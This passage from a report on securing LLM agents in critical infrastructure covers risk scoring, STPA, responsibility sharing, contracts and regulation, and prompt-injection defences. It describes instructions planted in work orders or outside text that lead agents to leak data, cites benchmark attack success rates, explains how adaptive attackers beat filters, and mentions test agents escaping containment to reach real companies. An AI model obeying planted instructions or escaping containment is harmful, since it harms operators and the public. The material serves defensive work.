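| Runs code | The agent reaches systems that nobody listed as tools | What can the machine running the code connect to? |
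| Changes records or settings | A wrong change disrupts service | Can staff undo the change, and how quickly? |
| Delegates to other agents | An error or excess privilege spreads | Whose permissions does the second agent use? |

Capabilities that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. If an agent reads outside text, searches confidential documents and sends email, an outsider can steal data by planting an instruction in that text that specifies what to find and where to send it. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this attack. The assessor should therefore go through combinations of capabilities as well as individual rows, using the drawing from the taint trace.

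Published threat lists are a useful check on the result. Besides OWASP's work, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. They caution that such frameworks focus on weaknesses of language models and may therefore miss attacks that only work on agents. CSA's *Supplementary references* describes Singapore's threat modelling guide as a systematic way for infrastructure owners to identify threats for their risk assessments.

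### Scoring likelihood and impact

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) has a guide, *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment for CII*, for owners of critical information infrastructure (CII), the computer systems behind essential services. It strongly encourages owners to score both likelihood and impact on common scales from 1 to 5, so that CSA can combine the results nationally and warn owners of risks that affect a whole sector. The guide's practices apply to all cybersecurity risk assessments, so an owner can also use them for an AI agent.

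TechTarget's *How to perform a cybersecurity risk assessment in 5 steps* rates likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (highly likely) and impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (very severe). It bases likelihood on how easily an attacker could discover, exploit and reproduce a weakness. Past frequency is a poor guide because cyber threats change much faster than floods or earthquakes. For impact, the assessor scores the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability separately and uses the highest score. An infrastructure operator should add a fourth score for safety, which NIST ranks first in operational technology (OT).

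A contractor could discover that instructions can be planted in repair reports by noticing that work orders quote old reports. Exploiting this weakness requires only the ability to file a report. How reliably the attack can be reproduced is harder to judge because the model's output is partly random. For example, if the planted instruction works in only 5% of runs and the agent reads it in 50 independent runs, the chance that it works at least once is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A low success rate per attempt can therefore still justify a high likelihood score.

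Many organisations multiply the likelihood and impact scores or look them up in a five-by-five grid. Multiplication treats the scores as quantities, but they are only ranks, so an impact of 4 may be a hundred times worse than an impact of 2. It also gives a frequent nuisance (5 × 1) the same result as a rare disaster (1 × 5). An operator can reduce these problems by requiring senior staff to review any risk with an impact of 5, whatever its likelihood.

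A deeper problem with the likelihood scores is that nobody knows how often agents fail in this kind of work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that small changes in wording can alter the results of current evaluations, which only partly reproduce real conditions. They conclude that these weaknesses can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

Even good tests provide little evidence about rare failures. If an agent passes all 300 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that runs 200 times a day would fail about twice a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work, but attackers will look for inputs unlike those tested. They also change their methods when one stops working and try harder when a target becomes more valuable,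 so a likelihood score is an estimate of their future behaviour as well as the agent's.

Scores are still useful for ranking risks if the assessor treats them carefully. A range, such as "2 to 4, no test data", shows the uncertainty better than a single 3. For attacks such as prompt injection, the assessor can also assume that the attack succeeds and estimate how likely serious harm would then be. That likelihood depends mostly on permissions and physical safeguards, which the operator can inspect. ISAGCA notes that industrial security assessors often use conditional likelihoods in the initial assessment.

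The second step, prioritising, should rely more on impact than on likelihood for the same reason. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is the most useful addition for infrastructure because some actions, such as releasing untreated sewage into a river, cannot be undone. When two risks have similar scores, the irreversible one should come first.

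### Finding harm that no single component causes

Assessing components one by one can miss harm that arises from their interactions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider this approach insufficient for agents and recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security extension, STPA-Sec. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed STPA for safety engineering. The method treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

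The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent, such as a district without water, and the hazardous states that could lead to them, such as having too few pumps in service. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on its own model of the process below it, and that model can be wrong.

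Imagine an agent that schedules pump maintenance. It can request that a pump come out of service, control-room staff approve the request, and the control system then isolates the pump. The agent's only feedback on the pumps is the status of their work orders. For each command, the analyst goes through four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example for "take pump B out of service" |
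|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that is needed | The agent makes no request although pump B is overheating, and the pump fails |
| The controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances | The agent requests the isolation of pump B while pump A is also out of service |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Pump B stops before the standby pump has started |
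| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | Pump B stays isolated after its repair, leaving no spare when demand rises |

The analyst then works out how each case could happen. In the second row, a crew might finish repairing pump A and close the work order before anyone has restarted the pump. The agent reads "completed", concludes that pump A is running and asks to isolate pump B. The person in the control room sees a routine request with a sensible explanation and approves it, and the district loses pressure.

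A component-by-component review might find nothing wrong here, because the database returned exactly what the crew entered, the agent followed its instructions, no attacker was involved, and a trained person approved the step. The fault is that the agent relies on the status of a work order instead of checking the state of the pump. A simple fix is for the software to require a live reading from pump A before it forwards the request. In STPA-Sec, the analyst also asks who could create the same situation deliberately, which here includes anyone able to close a work order.

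STPA takes time and needs people who know the plant. It produces no probabilities, so it cannot replace scoring. The diagram may leave out a command that a level 3 agent finds for itself, for example by running code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend STPA but do not report a trial on an LLM agent, so the case for it rests on its logic and its record in other fields. STPA is probably worth the effort for an agent that can affect physical equipment, partly because it covers safety and security in one analysis.

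### Choosing controls, and the state of the catalogues

In the third step, the operator matches controls to the risks at the top of the list. For each control, the assessor should record which risk it addresses and whether it lowers the likelihood or the impact. A filter for prompt injection lowers the likelihood, but it is hard to measure by how much. Removing the agent's permission to change set points prevents it from changing them through its own account, and the operator can verify the removal in a minute. If both controls would address the same risk, the operator should remove the permission first.

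The Singapore addendum and the joint agentic guidance contain the most specific controls for agents. Three broader catalogues can help an operator fit those controls into an existing security programme, but two of them were unfinished at the end of 2025.

NIST's planned series, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, would fit agents most closely because it includes overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) described the series in December 2025 as still in development.

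The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) was a preliminary draft at that point. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and planned to use them for an initial public draft. The Profile follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and describes outcomes for an organisation to achieve, whereas the overlays deal with specific controls. Megas and colleagues divide it into three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first matters most for an operator's own agent. An operator can use the draft to look for gaps, but should check for a newer version before writing it into a contract or an audit.

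For OT, the established catalogue is IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control systems. The operator divides a plant into zones, which group equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, the permitted connections between zones. Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4, based on the skill and resources of the attackers it has to withstand. The part on risk assessment first appeared in 2020 and the part on system requirements in 2013, both before LLM agents were in use, so they offer little help with prompt injection or autonomy levels. The parts are updated separately, so the operator needs to check the current edition of each.

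Zones still work well for agents. An assessor can place the agent in a zone of its own and treat every tool call as traffic through a conduit. If an agent in the office network reads the site historian, the drawing will show a conduit between them, and someone has to justify it. A hosted model adds another conduit, which leads outside the company.

### Assessing an agent that runs as a hosted service

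Many operators will rent an agent that runs on a vendor's computers. They usually cannot inspect the model, its training data, the vendor's standing instructions or the full record of each run. The vendor may also change the model without the operator noticing. This limits the assessment, but the operator can still examine everything on its own side of the connection:

- the data that it sends to the service, and whether any of it is confidential
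- the accounts and permissions behind each tool
- its own logs of the calls that arrive, which do not depend on the vendor's account of events
- the agent's behaviour on test tasks that the operator has written, including some with planted instructions
- the effect on operations if the service is slow, wrong or unavailable for a day.

For the rest, the operator depends on documents and contract terms. It can ask for independent test reports, notice of model changes, the names of subcontractors, and a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point buyers of agents to CISA's work on these lists. A test report describes one version under one set of conditions, so the operator should ask which version the report covers and whether the test included tools like those the operator uses.

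If the vendor leaves a question open, the assessor should assume the less favourable answer. An agent of unknown design counts as level 3, and its output counts as untrusted. This gives vendors a reason to disclose more, though it can seem harsh on careful ones. It also directs effort towards permissions, which the operator controls whatever the agent's design.

### Evaluating the residual risk

In the fourth step, the assessor rescores the risks with the controls in place and compares the results with the tolerances the organisation set at the start. These scores tend to be too low because it is easy to give a control full credit just for existing. The assessor should credit only controls that someone has tested in the actual workflow.

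Overlapping controls need particular care because they may miss the same attacks. If two filters each catch 90% of planted instructions and their misses are independent, only 1% of the instructions get past both, but up to 10% can do so if the filters rely on similar models and miss the same ones. The operator rarely knows which figure is closer, so the assessment should assume that the second filter reduces risk less than the first. A different kind of control, such as a limit on the agent's account, usually adds more protection than a second filter.

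If a risk still exceeds its tolerance, the operator can add controls, remove permissions, lower the autonomy level or return to the script it considered at the beginning. If the risk is within tolerance, a named person accepts it in writing. The risk register entry should record the scenario, both sets of scores, the evidence behind them, the date and the assumptions the decision depends on, such as "the agent cannot send email".

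### What triggers a new assessment

Those assumptions provide most of the triggers for reassessment. An agent can change considerably without any formal project, for example when a vendor updates the model or a helpful administrator adds a tool. Repeating the whole assessment each time would be impractical, and people would soon stop reporting changes. It makes more sense to repeat the part that the change affects:

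| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Behaviour tests and likelihood scores |
| New tool or wider permission | Capability list, impact scores and STPA |
| New data source or memory store | Taint trace |
| More freedom to choose steps | Autonomy level, and then everything else |
| Incident or near miss, at the operator or elsewhere | The scenarios that it resembles, and the credit given to any control that failed |

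The first row is easy to underestimate. A change of model could just as easily make an agent's behaviour worse as better, although newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replica test.

Outside events can also trigger a reassessment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to keep assessing agents against changing threat models and to arrange regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges. Regulators can also order a review. The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026) reports such an order in Singapore in May 2026. The government said its concern went beyond any single AI model. An operator under such an order should reassess its agents even if it hasn't changed them, because stronger attackers raise the likelihood scores of every agent that reads outside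 text.

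## Who is responsible for which controls?

No single organisation controls every part of an agent. A developer trains the model, a vendor usually writes the agent's standing instructions and runs the service, and the operator decides what the agent can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide their advice by stage, and a note at the head of each stage names its main audience:

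- **Design** is mainly for developers. It includes giving each agent its own identity and building in points where a person can intervene.
- **Development** is for developers and vendors, and includes adversarial testing and checks on third-party components.
- **Deployment** is for vendors and operators, and includes threat modelling, isolation and a phased introduction.
- **Operation** is also for vendors and operators, and includes monitoring, human approval and the management of privileges.

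The notes also suggest that operators use the first two lists when choosing an agent, and that developers check that their products can support the last two.

This division is a useful start, but the stages don't always match who can act. The development advice includes restricting an agent to an approved list of tools. A vendor can build that feature, but only the operator can block a tool on its own network. The operation advice includes monitoring an agent's internal reasoning, which an operator using a hosted service often cannot see. When a practice is addressed to "vendors and operators", they also have to decide who will do it.

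CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry coalition on AI security, sets a stricter rule that each component should have exactly one accountable party, even if several others work on it. In one example, a chatbot leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model's developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate, and the application's developer for input checks and limits on data access. The organisation using the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could read. Each party then has something specific to fix and cannot avoid fixing it by blaming another.

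### Ten controls and the evidence for them

Neither document assigns individual controls in enough detail for a purchase. For an agent that an operator rents from a vendor, a workable allocation would be:

| Control | Who can implement it | Who must verify it | Evidence that should pass between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist planted instructions | Developer | Vendor, then operator with its own test tasks | Attack test results, with the model version, number of attempts and success rate |
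| Marking outside text as untrusted before the model reads it | Developer of the agent | Vendor | Design description and results of tests with planted text |
| A separate identity for each agent | Developer builds it; operator registers it | Operator | List of identities and instructions for revoking each one |
| Least privilege | Operator | Someone at the operator who did not grant the access | Vendor's list of the permissions that each function needs |
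| Approved list of tools and versions | Vendor and operator | Operator | Software bill of materials and notice of new tools |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Developer builds the stopping point; operator decides which actions need it | Operator | Demonstration that the agent cannot go round it |
| Logs of tool calls | Vendor for the service; operator for its own systems | Operator, by comparing the two | Sample logs and a description of their format |
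| Model version control and rollback | Developer and vendor | Operator, by repeating its tests | Change notice and access to the earlier version |
| A way to stop the agent | Developer builds it; operator connects and staffs it | Operator, in a drill | Instructions, and the time each drill took |
| Separation of the agent from OT | Operator | OT engineers or an outside assessor | Vendor's list of every connection the agent needs |

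The operator helps verify nearly every control because it suffers the outage if one fails. It implements least privilege and the separation from OT on its own, but it needs the vendor's lists of permissions and connections to set tight limits.

CoSAI suggests a minimum set of documents for each kind of supplier. Model developers should provide a model card (a summary of the model's intended use, test results and limits), results of attack tests and a software bill of materials. Agent suppliers should document the agent's behaviour and how a person can override it. They should also provide a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor examines the supplier's security controls over a period of months. This audit covers the supplier's organisation, so it provides little evidence about whether a forged repair report could mislead the agent.

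### How the split moves with the type of service

The Singapore addendum uses a shared responsibility model that Microsoft published for its cloud customers. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility AI* divides an AI system into three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built around it, and the use that people make of it. Responsibility for security generally rests with whoever performs the task in question. An operator that rents a finished service therefore has fewer tasks than one that builds an agent on a rented model, and an operator that runs its own model has the most. CoSAI's framework adds detail, including who answers for each kind of instruction that the model receives. Together they give roughly this split:

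| Task | Hosted service | Agent built on a rented model | Agent and model run in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training, user accounts, data governance | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| The agent's standing instructions | Vendor | Operator | Operator |
| Instructions for planning and calling tools | Vendor | Vendor of the agent platform, if the operator uses one | Operator |
| Agent design and connections to tools | Vendor designs; operator configures | Operator | Operator |
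| Filters around the model | Vendor | Vendor supplies basic ones; operator adds its own | Operator |
| Choice of model | Vendor | Operator | Operator |
| Safeguards trained into the model | Developer | Developer | Developer, or operator if it trains the model |

An operator that moves from the first column to the second becomes a developer of the agent, so the joint agentic guidance's advice on design and development applies directly to it. This may surprise a utility whose staff think of the project as connecting a rented model to a database. Responsibility for the third row of the table may also be split. On a rented agent platform, the operator defines the agent's limits, but the vendor may write the text that governs how the agent plans within them. The operator should then ask to see that text or test its effects.

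An operator that runs an open model in-house can see what happens most clearly, but also has the most work to do. CoSAI makes the operator responsible for obtaining the model, adding safeguards and monitoring it. The operator may also have no vendor to warn it of newly discovered flaws.

Microsoft recommends starting with finished services because they require the least responsibility and expertise from the customer. Microsoft sells such services, but the advice is reasonable for a small water company with no AI engineers. A finished service leaves the operator with fewer tasks but not necessarily less risk, because the possible damage still depends on the agent's permissions, and the operator will have less information about why a hosted agent acted.

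### What the operator keeps under any contract

Vendors are fairly consistent about what they leave to customers. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* follows a long-standing approach in which cloud customers are always responsible for their data, devices, accounts and identities. Microsoft's *Transparency note* makes customers who build agents with its Foundry tools responsible for complying with the relevant laws and safety standards. Oracle's *AI agent security shared responsibility* describes a similar division, in which Oracle provides platform controls and customers govern how agents access data, use tools, start workflows and require oversight.

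These positions suit the vendors, but there is also a practical reason for them. A vendor doesn't know that pump A is out of service this week or that one district contains a hospital. Five duties therefore stay with the operator, whatever it has bought:

- deciding which tasks the agent may do and what it may access
- deciding which of its actions need a person's approval
- keeping the service running when the agent is wrong or unavailable
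- accepting or refusing the residual risk
- answering to regulators and the public.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when a person has to approve an action.

A contract may entitle the operator to compensation, but it doesn't usually change what the operator owes other people. In one case that CoSAI cites, an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement fares. A utility could likewise be liable if its agent wrongly told a district that its water was safe to drink.

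CoSAI also proposes that accountability for an agent's behaviour should move towards the application's developer and the agent's supplier as the agent becomes more autonomous. At the highest levels of autonomy, the developer and supplier would share accountability, which is hard to reconcile with CoSAI's rule of one accountable party. The proposal is of some use in negotiations, since a vendor that advertises an agent as needing no supervision should take responsibility for that claim. However, the operator of an essential service still chose to let the agent act unsupervised, and CoSAI leaves the operator accountable for setting the limits.

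### What to put in the contract

CoSAI's framework assigns accountability but leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts. Five terms matter most for security:

- **Logs.** The vendor should deliver a record of every tool call, with its time, the agent's identity, the content of the request and the result, to storage that the operator controls. The contract should fix the format and how long the vendor keeps its own copy.
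- **Notice of model changes.** The vendor should give notice, perhaps 30 days, before it changes the model, the standing instructions or the available tools. The operator needs the right to stay on the old version while it repeats its tests. Urgent security repairs need an exception, with notice as soon as they are in place.
- **Incident notice.** The deadline should be in hours and should run from suspicion, since confirmation can take weeks. The term should also cover incidents at the vendor's subcontractors and at other customers that use the same agent.
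- **Test results.** The operator should receive the failures as well as the summary, along with the version tested and the tools the agent had.
- **The right to test.** The operator should be able to attack the agent in a separate environment, within a written scope.

The incidents of 2026 suggest two additions to the contract. The first is to give the operator its own copy of the logs, so that it can look for trouble without waiting for the vendor. OpenAI was late to detect the Hugging Face intrusion, and a vendor can't give prompt notice of an intrusion it hasn't detected. The second is to add limits on the testers to the test term, because several agents reached real companies during badly contained exercises. The contract should name the systems in scope and require both sides to confirm that the test environment has no route to the internet or to live equipment.

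The operator also needs the right to suspend the agent without penalty. Staff will hesitate to stop it if a one-day suspension breaches a minimum-use commitment or triggers a long recommissioning process.

### Who owns the risk, and who may stop the agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that operators have a policy defining legal accountability and risk ownership for agents, but they do not say which post should own the risk. A sensible choice is the person already responsible for the service that would fail. For the leak agent, this is the distribution manager or the director above that manager. The IT department can run the agent and the security team can assess it, but neither is well placed to decide how many wasted crew visits the utility can tolerate.

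The owner must be able to reduce the agent's permissions or end its use; otherwise, the ownership is only nominal. If several agents work in sequence, one person should own the whole workflow, because errors often arise in the handovers between agents. Someone else should also check the controls, since an owner who promised savings from the agent has a reason to judge it safe.

Authority to stop the agent should be much wider than ownership. CoSAI gives an example with five tiers of intervention. Senior AI operations staff can pause an agent after a policy breach, an incident commander can halt it within about ten seconds of a safety violation, and the head of security or another executive can order an emergency shutdown. These tiers fit a technology company better than a pumping station at 3 a.m., when the executives are asleep. An organisation also usually appoints an incident commander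 only after it has recognised an incident, which takes longer than ten seconds.

Anyone on shift in the control room should be able to stop the agent without having to prove afterwards that the decision was right. Restarting it should require the owner's consent, because by then there is time to think. The operator has to decide beforehand what happens to a half-finished task, since abandoning a pump changeover midway could be worse than completing it. The vendor of a hosted service can often stop the agent too, so the contract should state when the vendor may do so and whom it must call.

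### What the EU AI Act requires

Unlike the voluntary guidance described so far, the EU AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2025, is binding. It divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. An operator that rents an agent is normally a deployer, and one that builds an agent and puts it into service under its own name is both.

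The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. In critical infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component performs a safety function, or endangers people or property if it fails. The Act's recitals give water pressure monitoring as an example and exclude components used solely for cybersecurity. The list doesn't mention wastewater, and railways and aviation come mainly under their own product laws.

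An agent that drafts work orders for leaks is probably not a safety component, because a bad draft delays a repair without directly endangering anyone. But its work is close enough to pressure monitoring that the utility should record why it classified the agent this way. An agent that can isolate pumps is much more likely to be a safety component.

| Subject | Provider's duty | Deployer's duty |
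|---|---|---|
| Use and risk | Run risk and quality management systems; supply instructions | Follow the instructions; monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a risk |
| Data | Govern the training and test data | Ensure that input data under its control are relevant and representative |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Assign competent, trained people with the authority to do so |
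| Logs | Build in automatic logging | Keep logs under its control for at least six months |
| Security | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Apply the security measures in the instructions |
| Before use | Assess conformity with the Act | Inform affected workers and their representatives |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities | Inform the provider first, then the authorities |

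Providers of critical infrastructure systems on this list carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. Deployers of these systems are exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act requires for some other high-risk uses.

Under the Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A utility that rents a general office assistant and connects it to pump controls could take on these duties without meaning to. The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

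These high-risk duties do not yet apply. According to National Law Review, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that will explain how providers can comply. Providers and deployers already have an AI literacy duty, which requires them to take measures to support their staff's understanding of the systems they use.

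The Act has no separate category for agents. They fall under its definition of an AI system, which refers to "varying levels of autonomy", but the Act has no specific rules on tool permissions or agents that create other agents.

### NIS2 and the US sector rules

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, already matters more for most European operators. It applies through national laws, generally to medium-sized and large organisations in energy, transport, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure and other sectors. It covers all of an operator's network and information systems, including an agent that has no safety function.

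Under NIS2, an operator's management body must approve the measures for managing cybersecurity risk and oversee how staff carry them out. Its members must take training, and national law must allow authorities to hold them liable for infringements. The measures must be proportionate to the risk. They include risk analysis, incident handling, continuity plans, access control, secure purchasing and development, and checks on whether the measures work. Operators must also consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier, which gives them a legal reason to ask an agent's vendor for evidence. NIS2 doesn't mention agents, and its recitals discuss AI mainly as a technology that could help detect attacks.

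In the US, the clearest binding example is the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the electricity grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. The standards require each company to name a senior manager with overall authority for compliance, and to control access and changes to important grid systems. They apply to an agent through the systems it runs on or can reach. An agent that reads outage requests may stay outside the strictest rules, but the information protection standards could still apply if it sends protected details of grid systems to a hosted model.

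CIP-013, the supply chain standard, is closest to the contract terms above. For its more important systems, a utility must have purchasing processes that cover incident notices from vendors, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, software integrity checks and remote access controls. But the standard does not cover the actual contract terms or whether the vendor honours them, so a utility can ask for incident notice, buy from a vendor that refuses to give it, and still comply. The required processes also include nothing equivalent to notice that a model's behaviour has changed.

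America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and resilience, including the security of electronic and automated systems. They must review the assessment at least every five years, but a utility could introduce and replace several agents in that time. Neither this law nor the CIP standards have rules specifically for AI agents.

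In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divided responsibility for AI in all these sectors among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies, with recommendations for each. The framework came from an advisory board set up under a presidential order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The framework is now mainly of historical interest, and the guidance of 2025 and 2026 deals with agents much more directly.

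### Can operators manage risks that they cannot see?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners expect a great deal of operators. One of their prerequisites is that a system should include only components that its owner "fully understands" and whose risks the owner accepts. Read literally, this would rule out almost every agent, because nobody fully understands a large language model, including its developer, and an operator that rents one knows even less.

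Industry responses to Singapore's draft addendum raised practical problems with implementing its controls. AmCham Singapore's *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) praised the idea of taint tracing but asked how companies could trace untrusted data throughout a system's life without building expensive new systems. It also asked what counts as "adequate" human oversight of irreversible decisions, and how people could oversee agents that act faster than they do. The chamber, which represents nearly 650 companies, welcomed that the addendum was not mandatory. The security company CrowdStrike (2025) argued that taint tracing and continuous monitoring depend on rich, timely data from many systems, and that a single platform for security data makes both much easier. The second claim warrants more caution than the first because CrowdStrike sells security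 platforms.

A discussion paper by CSA and the research organisation FAR.AI treats agent security as a responsibility shared among developers, vendors, enterprises, users, regulators and researchers. The joint agentic guidance from six agencies says organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly, and should prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. On this view, an operator doesn't need to inspect the model's internal workings if it has limited what the model can do.

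That answer is persuasive for permissions, which an operator can check for itself, and for a first taint trace, which it can do on paper. It is weaker for controls that depend on the vendor. An operator can detect an unannounced change to a hosted model only through its effects, and it cannot check logs that it never receives. The industry's complaint is fair here, and advice to operators alone won't solve the problem.

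EU law partly closes this gap, but it helps some operators more than others. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build AI systems on a model documentation of its capabilities and limits. An operator that builds its own agent on a rented model can therefore get this documentation, while one that rents a finished agent depends on what the vendor passes on. From December 2027, the high-risk rules would entitle an operator renting a finished agent to instructions for use, but only if the agent counts as high-risk.

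Operators also differ in bargaining power. A national grid company may be able to negotiate notice of model changes, while a town's water department will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Small operators could buy jointly or ask a sector association to negotiate for them. Until they have better terms, they can give the agent read-only access or use a script instead.

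## What must be built in and tested before deployment?

Before connecting an agent to anything, an operator needs defences against prompt injection and evidence that they work. Developers can train the model to resist planted instructions, filter what it reads, or design the surrounding software so that outside text cannot choose the agent's actions. These options run roughly from least to most dependable, but the stronger ones can also stop the agent from finishing legitimate work.

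### Instruction hierarchies and training

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to give the model a clear instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's standing instructions above the user's request, and both above text that arrives through tools. Developers train the model on examples in which instructions of different ranks conflict, and reward it for obeying the higher-ranked one. A simpler option that needs no training is for the software to put markers around outside text or repeat the user's request after every tool result.

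Training has made the best models considerably harder to attack. According to The Decoder, attackers failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 of Anthropic's browser test scenarios. On a broader benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

A model that resists attacks in one setting can be much more vulnerable in another. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, an earlier model, Opus 4.6, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. Some old maintenance software in infrastructure has only a graphical interface, so an agent would have to work through its screens, and a vendor's result for a coding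 agent would be poor evidence of how well the agent resists attacks there.

Cheaper or older models may also be weaker against attacks. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October that includes models such as GPT-4o-mini, reports that an average of 19.6% of attack runs succeeded when the agents had no added defences.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and no model resisted every attempt. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant.

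Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants did not run out of ideas. Unlike most real attackers, they could read the agent's conversation beforehand, so the researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. The competition is now recurring, with several rounds in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Why a filter is not enough

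An input filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that inspects text before the agent reads it. It may block the whole document or remove the suspicious part. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such filters but say that input controls only "partially mitigate" many common risks.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of planted instructions and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%, and on average ten do. An attacker has an even chance of success within 69 attempts. A filter that stops 99.9% still has a 63% chance of letting at least one of the 1,000 through. Anyone who can submit fault reports through a web form can make 1,000 attempts with little effort.

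Real attempts are not independent. If they were, a 17.8% success rate per attempt against Opus 4.6 would make at least one success in 200 attempts almost certain, but the measured figure was 78.6%. Some tasks probably resist every variation of an attack. But attackers can learn from their failures, which a fixed list of test attacks doesn't capture.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attackers gain by learning from earlier attempts. It tested ten defences with a fixed attack and then with an adaptive, automated attacker that could see only whether its attempts succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28.0% of the time. For another filter, DataFilter, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. The attacker had only six rounds to improve each attempt, so these are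 not worst-case figures.

The risk also depends on how precisely the user words the task. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified the whole action, and in 54.2% when it left the choice of action to outside content. "Deal with whatever is in the inbox" is therefore a riskier instruction than "draft a work order for the leak in district 12". An operator can reduce this risk with very little effort by rewriting its task templates to specify the action.

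Filters also block useful text. When there was no attack, PIGuard and a similar filter, ProtectAI, reduced the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half. Such filters could stop genuine repair procedures from reaching the leak agent, because those procedures consist largely of instructions.

Checks in ordinary code can be more dependable than a model's own defences when the rule is exact. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When application code checked each response before the user saw it, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks. This result doesn't extend to every kind of harm, because code can recognise a known password more easily than a plausible but false work order.

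### CaMeL: keeping outside text away from the plan

The strongest designs assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and they limit what can happen as a result. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes one such design, CaMeL, which uses two language models. One plans the task and never sees outside text, while the other reads outside text and has no tools.

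Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, extend CaMeL to groups of agents and publish a complete run on an industrial maintenance task. The user asks which sensors on a particular chiller could help to detect an overheating compressor. In simplified form, the run goes as follows:

1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the chiller's sensor list, asks a second agent which sensors are relevant, and composes an answer. The program includes a fallback in case the second agent returns an error.
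2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the sensor list in a variable without showing it to the planning model.
3. The interpreter records where each value came from. Anything it computes from the sensor list keeps that label, much as in a taint trace on paper.
4. When the results need reading, the program passes them to the second model, which returns an answer in a form that the program has specified.
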